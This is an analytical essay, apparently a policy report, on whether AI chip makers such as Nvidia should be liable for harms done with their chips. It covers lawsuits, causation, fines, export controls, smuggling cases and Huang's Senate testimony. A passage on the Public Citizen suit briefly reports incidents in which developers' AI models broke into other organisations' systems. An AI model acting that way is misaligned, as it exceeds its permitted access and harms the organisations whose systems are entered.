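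Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July 2026, as Curriden reported in *Judge: Ukrainian Plaintiffs Failed to Plead Causation Against TI, Tech Firms*. He held that the plaintiffs had not shown that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries and that the injuries wouldn't have happened without it. But he rejected the argument that federal law ruled out the claims. For chip makers, this means that obeying or enforcing export controls doesn't necessarily replace state liability law. Other courts may disagree with this one trial judge's opinion, and the plaintiffs may have appealed or filed a new complaint since.

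The patient could trace the chips more easily than the Ukrainian plaintiffs could. If police seized the two servers, the secret key in each H100 could identify the chip, whereas a missile leaves wreckage with parts from many suppliers. But the patient would still have to show that Nvidia did something wrong and that the attack would not have happened without it. Nvidia sold these chips lawfully, and the group bought them second-hand. If the group could just as easily have bought AMD's GPUs, a court might decide that Nvidia's conduct made no difference.

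Plaintiffs are still trying other claims. In August 2026, another group of Ukrainians sued Ubiquiti, an American maker of network equipment, in New York. Their complaint, DiCello Levitt's *Kovalenko et al. v. Ubiquiti Inc* (2026), includes claims of negligent entrustment, public nuisance and defective design. If a court accepted the design claim, victims of AI attacks would probably copy it and argue that a chip maker should have designed its chips to be harder to misuse.

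### Whom the Public Citizen suit names

The largest American lawsuit over the dangers of advanced AI leaves chip makers out. On 12 November 2026 the campaign group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) calls the defendants the "Frontier AI Companies" and accuses them of building systems they don't understand and can't control. Nvidia and AMD are not defendants, and although Google makes TPUs, it is being sued only over the models it develops.

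*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop AI developers from developing or deploying new models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices but doesn't provide damages. Much of their evidence consists of the developers' own warnings about AI and of incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. None of this would be easy to use against a chip maker. An order against the developers could still cost Nvidia a lot of business, because they are among the largest users of its chips.

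### What a statute would have to change

To make chip makers pay for harm done with chips that aren't defective, lawmakers would have to create a duty to people the chip maker never dealt with, and state clearly that victims don't need to prove intent or substantial participation. Congress has sometimes done the opposite. Besides the gun statute, it passed a law in 1998 to protect companies that supply materials and parts for medical implants, as DuPont had done.

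The statute would also need a rule on causation. One model is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about a drug that had harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters couldn't tell which of the many manufacturers had made their mothers' pills, so California's highest court allowed them to recover from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. Under such a rule, Nvidia would pay $6.55 million of a $10 million loss and Google about $2.2 million, by Voronoi's figures for late 2025. But the comparison isn't a fair one for chips, because every company in *Sindell* had sold the harmful drug, while Google would be paying for attacks that criminals had carried out with Nvidia's GPUs, which weren't defective.

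Fines would avoid the problem of proving causation. When the authorities penalised the Bank of Boston in 1985, they had to prove that it had failed to report transactions, not that anyone had suffered as a result. Congress could similarly set fines for chip makers that skip a customer check or ship a chip without a working location function. Fines wouldn't compensate the patient, but chip makers could know in advance what the law required of them.

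Such a statute could also help victims in court through negligence per se, unless Congress ruled that out. The victim would normally have to belong to the group the law was meant to protect. Export controls are a poor basis for a claim by a patient injured in an American hospital, because their purpose is national security and foreign policy. A law about the safety of AI models would be a much better basis for that claim.

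### Constitutional and administrative limits

Even a clearly written statute could face constitutional challenges. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines those based on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the First, which protects free speech. It recommends narrow measures that protect privacy and warns against invasive demands for data.

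A law that made chips report what their owners were doing would raise the Fourth Amendment question most directly. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a bank's customers have no protected privacy in records they have given it, which favours know-your-customer checks. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it refused to extend that reasoning to a phone company's records of a person's movements. A list of data centres that contain H100s is much less revealing than those records. A detailed log of a company's calculations, however, could expose trade secrets or private conversations.

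In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A compute-reporting law would probably also need to let chip makers and cloud providers contest demands for information in the same way.

The First Amendment becomes relevant when the government limits what people may run. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* argues that a cap on computation could restrict expression, because AI systems produce text, pictures and video. A cap that applied equally to every use would be easier to defend than a list of forbidden models, especially if officials chose the models based on their potential output. Lawyers disagree about whether a model's weights count as speech.

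The certificate scheme would face an older objection because it requires permission before anyone can run a powerful model. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court let film censors require advance approval only if they decided quickly, went to court promptly to keep a film off the screen, and proved there that the First Amendment didn't protect it. If courts treated models like films, a certificate authority couldn't leave a developer waiting for months while it worked out how to test for safety.

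Some states are adding their own limits on regulation. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 allows the state government to restrict private use of computing only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A valid federal statute would override the act.

Federal agencies probably can't impose the broader duties on their own. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading. BIS can require an exporter to find out where its chips go because Congress gave it power over exports, but a rule that made Nvidia check the models an American company runs in the United States would need a new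 law.

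## What incentives a duty would create

A chip maker with a new duty can comply, stop selling to some customers or treat the penalties as a cost of business. Its choice will depend largely on the profit from a sale, the expected penalty and the cost of checking the customer.

### A model of a single sale

Suppose a chip maker is about to sell to a customer it knows little about. There is a 1% chance that the customer will do something with the chips for which the law punishes the chip maker. A check costs $200,000 and always exposes a bad customer. Call the profit on the sale *P*, the chance of punishable harm *q*, the penalty *F* and the cost of the check *c*. On average, the chip maker then gains:

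- *P* − *qF* if it sells without checking
- (1 − *q*)*P* − *c* if it checks and sells only to a customer who passes
- nothing if it refuses

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Customer and penalty | Profit | Penalty | Sell unchecked | Check first | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large customer, heavy penalty | 10 | 100 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 0 | Check |
| Large customer, light penalty | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 0 | Ignore the duty |
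| Small customer, heavy penalty | 0.1 | 100 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | Refuse |

The chip maker turns away the small customer because the check would cost the company twice what it would earn from the sale, even though the small customer is no more dangerous than the large one.

Checking is better than ignoring the duty when *q*(*F* − *P*) is greater than *c*. In the first row, the expected benefit is 1% of $90 million, or $900,000, and the check costs $200,000. If the check exposes only some bad customers, the benefit shrinks in proportion, so in this example the check has to catch at least 22% of them to be worthwhile. A check on where the chips are might catch that many, but a check on whether a customer's model is dangerous probably couldn't, since nobody has a dependable test. Lawmakers could raise the penalty to make even a poor check worthwhile, but that would also make more sales unprofitable.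 If no check works at all, the chip maker can only sell or refuse, and with a penalty above $1 billion it would refuse the large customer too.

### What fines cost Nvidia

The closest existing penalties are for breaking export controls, which govern who gets a product, not whether a model is safe. BIS's *Penalties* lists a maximum civil fine of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation.

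In February 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) listed recent fines against the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, the design-software company Cadence and the engineering company Exyte. In June, Morales (2026) reported that the German company Bosch had agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to Huawei. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or about $30 million of profit an hour.

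| Company | Penalty | Time Nvidia needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $252 million | 8.4 hours |
| Cadence | $95 million | 3.2 hours |
| Bosch | $36 million | 1.2 hours |
| Exyte | $1.5 million | 3 minutes |

None of these fines would threaten Nvidia, but the comparison makes them look weaker than they are. In the model, a fine's effect depends on its size relative to the profit on the same sale. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it earns about $75 million on $100 million of chips, before research and other overheads. The maximum fine for that sale would be $200 million. A company that cared only about money would therefore make an illegal sale if it thought the chance of being fined was below 37.5%. If the fine were half the value of the sale, as Bosch's was, Nvidia would still be $25 million ahead after paying it.

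The chance of being caught that would cancel the profit depends heavily on how officials count violations. If each illegally shipped H100 were a separate violation, the $374,474 fine would be about 15 times the chip's $25,000 price, and a 5% chance would be enough. If each shipment were a single violation, the chance would again have to be 37.5%.

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, notes that more than two-thirds of Nvidia's revenue comes from customers headquartered in the United States. By that measure, sales to everyone else were worth up to $38 billion in the latest quarter. Losing those sales would cost Nvidia far more than any of these fines, but it would also cut US allies off from their main supplier, so the threat isn't very believable for a first offence.

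American officials seem to agree that the fines are too low. Peters, who works on export enforcement, argued this year that the maximum was insufficient, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Pending legislation could raise it, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*.

### More care and more refusals

Bars provide good evidence that sellers become more careful when they are liable for harm their customers cause. Many American states have dram shop laws, which let someone injured by a drunk driver sue the bar that kept serving the driver. A 2011 review for the Community Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of American public health experts, found that these laws were typically associated with about 6% fewer deaths in alcohol-related crashes. Nvidia, however, can't observe a customer's model the way a bartender can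 see that a customer is drunk.

Under pressure from export controls, Nvidia has become more careful about who buys its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that the company had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

The refusals in the third row of the model have a close parallel in banking. Banks that fear penalties under money-laundering rules often close the accounts of whole groups of customers, which regulators call de-risking. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report and estimated that 80% had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. It estimated that the same share had limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers drew closer official scrutiny.

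Companies that send migrants' wages home are among the most affected. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 28% of the money transfer companies that replied said they no longer had access to banking services. Companies that had lost access may have been more likely to reply, and some of them may have been laundering money. But in 2023 the US Treasury concluded that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions to drop customers. This fits the model, in which a small account isn't worth the cost of checking it.

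The equivalent customers for AI chips would be universities, start-ups and new cloud companies in countries that smugglers use. Most could still rent chips from a large provider, so being refused a sale would harm them less than losing a bank account. Refusals would also push more of the world's computing power towards the few companies that already own most of it.

Penalties can produce too many reports as well as too many refusals. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf" that if fines for failing to report a money launderer are too high, banks report almost everything, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. A chip maker fined heavily for every suspicious customer it failed to report would also report almost everything. BIS, which would need ten more employees to run the Chip Security Act, could not read all the reports.

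### Reasons not to know

If a chip maker is liable only for what it knew, it can protect itself by learning less. Patent law has had this problem for decades. American courts can triple the damages against a company that infringes a patent deliberately, which normally requires knowing about the patent. In 2003, the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri described how lawyers therefore told engineers not to read patents, even though patents are published so that people can learn from them.

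Caro thinks Nvidia's whole business worked without this kind of knowledge. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore, while less than 2% of its shipments went there. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise invoices. The figures show that a very large company could do business for years without its accounts revealing where its products ended up. They don't show that Nvidia deliberately avoided finding out, since the arrangement is ordinary and Nvidia published both figures itself.

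On the legal side, Huang told the Senate that, in his view, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert" them to China. A company can say this more easily if it asks fewer questions about its buyers.

Export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and the guidance to exporters includes the instruction "Do not self-blind". The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. But that ruling requires a plaintiff to show that the company believed wrongdoing was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, so a mere failure to investigate is not enough.

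Deliberate ignorance would be even harder to prove with AI models, because customers want privacy and Nvidia already sells it as confidential computing. If signed readings from a chip could be used as evidence that Nvidia should have noticed a dangerous training run, its lawyers would have a reason to recommend collecting fewer readings. Nvidia could truthfully say that hospitals and banks had asked it to collect less.

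### Judging customers' products while investing in them

A chip maker that must approve models also gains power over the companies that develop them. AT&T had similar power when it ran most of the American telephone network and made telephones. It forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment, saying it might damage the network. After the Federal Communications Commission ended the ban in its *Carterfone* decision of 1968, AT&T made customers rent a protective device from it to connect a competitor's equipment. In the 1970s the commission replaced this requirement with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet.

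Nvidia's financial interests in AI are much more complicated than AT&T's were in telephones. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026, almost 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). It has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other and with many of its other customers. It has promised $32 billion to neoclouds and guaranteed $118 billion of credit, including $105 billion for a single data-centre project in Ohio.

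Nvidia develops models as well as chips. It announced the Nemotron 3 family of open models in December 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). In March 2026 it set up a coalition with eight AI companies, including Mistral AI and Perplexity, to develop open models as good as the best available (NVIDIA, 2026). If Nvidia had to approve models, it would be examining those of its direct competitors.

Nvidia will soon have even more influence over open models if it completes its purchase of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) gave the price as $12.93 billion and said developers had shared more than 3 million models on the site. He promised that it would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. A duty to keep dangerous models off its chips would give Nvidia a legal reason to reject some of those models, and outsiders would find it hard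 to tell whether it had rejected a model for safety or commercial reasons.

The US Justice Department is examining whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). A wider investigation, begun under President Biden, covers Nvidia's stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers. The department has not announced any finding against Nvidia.

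A duty might lead Nvidia to favour the developers it has invested in. Its accounts suggest that this incentive is fairly small for now. Its shareholdings brought in net gains of $1.8 billion in the latest quarter, about 2% of its operating income of $77.5 billion. Nearly all its profit comes from selling to everyone, and a reputation for blocking some customers would put those sales at risk. A commission of 15 to 30% on models, as the LessWrong proposal suggests, would give Nvidia a stronger incentive to favour some developers over others.

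Leniency by chip makers is a bigger danger. Suppose a neocloud rents chips to a developer that breaks the safety rules, and Nvidia has guaranteed $5 billion of the neocloud's debt. If Nvidia cut off the neocloud, Nvidia would lose a customer and might have to repay the guaranteed debt. An analyst quoted by Osmonbekov called Nvidia "double exposed" to a fall in AI spending, and strict enforcement against its customers would expose it in the same two ways.

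### Nvidia's own risk assessment

Nvidia already has a procedure for judging whether AI models are dangerous. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company applies it to its own models and AI products.

A first assessment rates the risk from each model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy on a scale of 1 to 5, and the highest rating becomes the model's risk level. A program that monitors stock levels in a shop might be at level 1. A general-purpose model with undefined capabilities is at level 5, and an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, has to approve its detailed assessment.

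That second assessment gives each possible harm a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Higher numbers are worse, so a harm that is hard to detect gets more points for detectability. For example, a harm with a medium probability (3) that is permanent (2), instantaneous (2), hard to detect (1) and random (2) scores 3 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 36. If a filter on users' requests reduces the probability to very low (1), the score falls to 12. The method makes engineers consider the same factors each time, but the scores are judgements, and a score of 36 doesn't mean that a harm is three times as dangerous as one that scores 12.

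The procedure doesn't make the sale of a chip depend on what the buyer's model can do. Graphics processors appear in it mainly as a way to test models faster. The know-your-customer checks it mentions apply to heavy users of Nvidia's models, not to buyers of the company's hardware. Outside developers can choose whether to use Nvidia's free tools, such as Garak, which searches language models for weaknesses. The closest thing to a control on customers is a plan to restrict the fine-tuning of frontier models in one of Nvidia's software products.

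The strictest level may rarely apply even to Nvidia's own models. Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, and wrote in August 2025 that Nvidia had none in development. A model that equalled the best would fall outside that definition, though its wide range of abilities could still put it at level 5. The definition matters more now that the coalition is aiming for "frontier-level" open models.

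The document shows that Nvidia has staff who could assess a model. It also confirms that they can do little after a release, since Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk once people can download the weights.

### Customers who turn to other chips

Some customers might respond to a duty by avoiding the chips it covers. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under ITAR, its export rules for weapons. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, developed a satellite without American parts, advertised it as "ITAR-free", and sold it to Chinese operators. Congress relaxed the rules in 2013. ITAR is an export control, not a safety duty, but the case shows that buyers and suppliers will redesign a complicated product to escape unwelcome conditions.

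The cost of a duty would probably matter less to AI chip customers than the conditions attached to it. At a 75% gross margin, a $25,000 chip costs Nvidia about $6,250 to make. A company that designs its own chip avoids much of the remaining $18,750, though it has to pay for the design. Google and Amazon already had good reasons to develop their own chips, and a safety function that added 1%, or $250, to the price would add little to those reasons. Customers might react much more strongly to a function that let a foreign government switch the chip off.

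A duty on sales would also not cover the chips that companies build for themselves. If Google puts its TPUs in its own data centres, there is no sale and no customer to check. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the duty to every chip in a large data centre, whoever designed it.

A new duty would drive few Chinese customers to Huawei that aren't already buying from it, because Nvidia has little business left to lose in China. Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the current quarter assumes no sales of AI computing hardware for data centres there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The customers Nvidia could still lose are in places like Malaysia and the Gulf states, where Huawei could advertise chips without American controls if it could make enough of them.

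### Four ways to design the duty

Lawmakers can influence these effects by choosing the form of the duty. Strict liability would make the chip maker pay for any harm the law covers, however careful it was. A negligence rule with a safe harbour would protect it from liability if it carried out a defined list of checks. A licence condition would forbid the sale of chips that lacked a required function or whose maker skipped a required check. The government could also pay chip makers for safety features that independent testers have verified.

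| Effect | Strict liability | Negligence with safe harbour | Licence condition | Payment for features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care in choosing customers | Stronger, if checks work | Stronger, up to the listed checks | Only as far as the condition requires | Little change |
| Refusal of lawful customers | Much stronger | Weaker, if the checks are cheap | Weaker | None |
| Avoidance of knowledge | Weaker | Weaker, if the list requires asking | Little change | None |
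| Power over customers | Stronger | Weaker, if a regulator writes the list | Weaker, if a regulator decides | Little change |
| Shift to other chips | Stronger | Moderate | Stronger where buyers dislike the function | Weaker |

The first two designs would lead the chip maker to opposite decisions about the small customer from the model. Suppose a shorter check costs $20,000 and catches half of all bad customers. Under strict liability, the chip maker would refuse the sale, because it would have to pay for the harm done by the bad customers the check missed and would lose about $420,000 on an average sale. With a safe harbour, it would do the short check, make the sale and earn about $80,000. But one sale in 200 would go to a bad customer, and the victims could not recover anything from the chip maker.

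Strict liability has the advantage that ignorance is no defence, but it encourages companies to move risky business into small firms that can't pay damages. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. A chip maker could similarly leave its risky sales to distributors with few assets, unless the law also made it liable for those sales.

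Under a safe harbour, a company that has done the listed checks has no legal reason to do more, even if a customer still looks suspicious. The protection should therefore end when the company has clear evidence of wrongdoing, though that would bring back some of the incentive not to look. BIS already has an intermediate option for violations that are neither trivial nor egregious. It can settle without a fine if the company accepts training and compliance requirements, according to *Higher penalties other measures seek to incentivize export compliance*. Bosch, which helped investigators, became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy that rewards cooperation, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

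A licence condition applies whether or not anyone has been harmed. It suits a function with a clear result, such as responding to a location request, because an inspector can test the chip and the chip maker knows before the sale what it has to provide. A condition like "the customer's models must be safe" is much less suitable, because the regulator would have to define "safe" or leave that to Nvidia.

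Paying for safety features would avoid most of the bad effects, since nobody would have to refuse a customer or remain ignorant to get the money. The United States did something similar for electronic health records, paying hospitals that used certified systems. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha found in 2017 that the yearly rise in adoption among eligible hospitals went from 3.2 percentage points before the payments began to 14.2 points afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, it went from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

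Paying chip makers 1% of their chips' price would cost about $4.3 billion a year at Nvidia's current data-centre sales. Taxpayers may question why a company that earns $65 billion in a quarter needs the money. Payment would also do nothing about a chip maker that sells to a customer it should have refused.

The verification would also have to be strict. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sold health-record software, agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims that it had cheated on its certification. The software was supposed to look up any drug by a standard code, but according to the US government, the company had programmed in only the 16 codes it knew would be tested.

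## Have controls on chips moved responsibility in practice?

US export controls, which BIS has applied to advanced AI chips since October 2022, are the best available test of whether a government can make the chip industry take responsibility for what happens after a sale. Four years of results can show whether companies check their customers more carefully under pressure, how well the checks work against buyers who lie, and which company in the supply chain does them.

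The results can't show whether similar duties would make AI models safer, because the legality of a sale depends mainly on where the chips are going and who is behind the order. A Chinese hospital that wants chips to read X-rays may need a licence, while an American developer that has never tested its model for dangerous abilities can buy the same chips without one. Stopping all smuggling would not make models trained in American data centres any safer.

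### What foundries must presume

Foundries took on the clearest new duty. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found that TSMC had made the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC had apparently made the die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million such dies. Each could do roughly a third as many operations a second as an H100, so if all of them worked, together they would match more than 600,000 H100s.

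TSMC had known the name of its customer but not who would get the chips. BIS responded with a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which foundries had to follow from 31 January 2025. Companies had asked for clearer guidance on how to confirm that a chip was slow enough to export freely. BIS gave them a presumption, which works roughly like this:

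1. A designer orders a logic chip made with a process of the 16-nanometre class or finer. That includes every leading AI chip, but also most phone processors.
2. The foundry must presume that the chip is a restricted one meant for data centres. It then needs a licence to send the chip to China, for example.
3. The foundry can drop the presumption if BIS has approved the designer. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent, Alphabet. Designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could also qualify, at least for a time, by giving the foundry know-your-customer information that it had to report to BIS.
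4. For other designers, the foundry or an approved packaging company has to confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises in later years for some chips without high-speed memory.

A foundry can check the 30-billion-transistor limit against the size of the die it makes. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon, or about 98 million per square millimetre. At that density, 30 billion transistors take up about 305 square millimetres, so a much larger die exceeds the limit, however the designer describes it. This makes a presumption workable for foundries. A chip maker told to presume that every model was dangerous would have no similar test, because it could not tell from a model's file size or power use whether the model was safe.

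Evidence that foundries changed their conduct is limited. Chinese trade media reported in early 2025 that TSMC had told Chinese designers it would withhold chips of this class from 31 January unless an approved company packaged them. But TSMC had already stopped supplying some AI chips to Chinese customers in November 2024, reportedly on written orders from the US government. So TSMC first changed its behaviour because of the discovery of the Huawei dies, and the rule then required similar caution from every foundry. No published data show how many orders foundries have refused since.

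BIS tightened the presumption in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, chip designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised now have fewer ways to overcome it, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. The change targets companies from restricted countries that use manufacturers elsewhere to make their advanced chips.

### Smuggled chips and prosecutions

Foundry rules don't stop someone from legally buying a finished Nvidia chip and then smuggling it to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing in 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that the median is little more than an informed guess. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s, they would have cost about $3.5 billion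 at $25,000 each and been enough for almost five simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring.

Criminal cases give a better idea of how the smuggling works. In August 2025 the United States charged two Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips to China. Prosecutors said the two used a small California company and sent goods through Singapore and Malaysia. Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cited the case when asking Congress for a hearing.

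The Justice Department announced a bigger smuggling case that December. Prosecutors said the network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, and that people working for it had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. As Reuters (2025) reported, President Trump said the same day that he would allow H200 sales to China, so buyers there could soon apply to get those chips legally.

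In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security set out the new sales policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which added checks after delivery. The final recipient in China must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This makes the Chinese buyer responsible for policing its own users, although American officials have little power to inspect how well it does so. The policy also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers.

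In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men tied to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). If the charges are true, this one channel moved so much hardware that the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range looks too low.

The defendants in these cases were traders, middlemen and people close to a server maker. Nvidia was not charged, partly because a criminal conviction under export law requires proof of deliberate wrongdoing, which is easier to find against someone who relabeled boxes than against a supplier that might have asked more questions. So far, criminal punishment has mostly threatened the people who moved the chips, though Congress has questioned Nvidia.

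### Megaspeed

US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, diverted chips to China. The company is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

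The law has treated moving chips differently from renting them out. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS had held since 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its rules. Shipping a restricted GPU from Singapore to Shanghai without a licence was illegal, but letting a Shanghai company use the same GPU over the internet generally wasn't. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's current claims about the legality of past remote-access deals "contestable".

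Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that he first learned of a US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, five to 18 months later.

Huang's reason for the decision shows that a chip maker can inspect a customer's hardware but may not be shown all of it. Computers with Nvidia chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. Nvidia's inspectors went to look at the boxes Megaspeed had. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang said they eventually "got the impression" that Megaspeed was keeping some of the boxes from them. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped further sales.

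Nvidia could inspect only what Megaspeed let it see, and it could refuse new orders but not recover chips it had already sold. An inspection also shows only where the chips are that day. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang had claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips, some of which are now reportedly in a data-centre project in Shanghai (transcript in Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). Huang's claim and the Shanghai report could both be true if the chips moved after the count.

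Even so, Nvidia eventually dropped Megaspeed, a very large customer, for obstructing an inspection. This was about 17 months before the November 2026 rule, and before any court had found that Megaspeed had broken the law. If Nvidia had cared only about the next order, it would probably have accepted an excuse about the boxes.

### Huang's testimony to the Senate

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In his opening statement, Chairman Tim Scott listed three ways round the controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

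Huang conceded the first, telling Scott that, "regretfully", he did believe smugglers were moving computers that contained Nvidia's chips. NPR describes this as his first public acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China. He had long denied this, and in March Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks had asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether such denials had misled officials deciding on Nvidia's export licences. Huang also conceded that, until recently, he had not seen Nvidia's role in geopolitics clearly enough.

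Jensen Huang denied that Nvidia had broken export law or knowingly diverted chips. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any, though it was still investigating Megaspeed and its affiliates. When Warren accused him of lying about diversion, he replied that he had believed what he said at the time, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He also defended Nvidia's argument in licence applications that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology.

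Huang said chips leak further down the supply chain, "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". According to him, every company along the way has to comply with export law, and chips can still leak even if Nvidia fully complies. He also said in his written statement that no company can stop smuggling on its own and that industry and government have to work on it together.

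That fairly describes how most chips travel, but it is a weaker defence in the case of Megaspeed, because Nvidia knew the company well enough to inspect its data centres and blacklist it. It also doesn't settle what Nvidia should do when a distant buyer looks suspicious. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto told Huang she couldn't tell whether he was showing "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". The difference would matter in court, because export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge but doesn't treat carelessness that way.

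Documents could settle more of this than the hearing did. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the government told Nvidia. If officials warned Nvidia about Megaspeed in 2024, the later sales will be much harder to defend. AP also reports that Nvidia's general counsel gave contradictory testimony the day before. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

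### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of the gap on remote access when it took effect on 19 November, two weeks before the hearing. It uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI, following the wording of an executive order, but it covers the familiar data-centre chips.

Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to supply such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, above all China. BIS will decide applications case by case.

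Export regulations define knowledge to include "awareness of a high probability", which officials may infer if a seller ignored what it knew or avoided finding out more. Suppose a server maker gets an order for 2,000 H100s from a data centre in Johor. The buyer advertises in Chinese, borrowed its money from a Chinese technology company and won't say who its tenants are. BIS could argue that the server maker had knowledge even if the buyer never mentioned a Chinese customer. If the buyer instead produced convincing contracts with Malaysian banks that turned out to be forged, the server maker would have a good defence.

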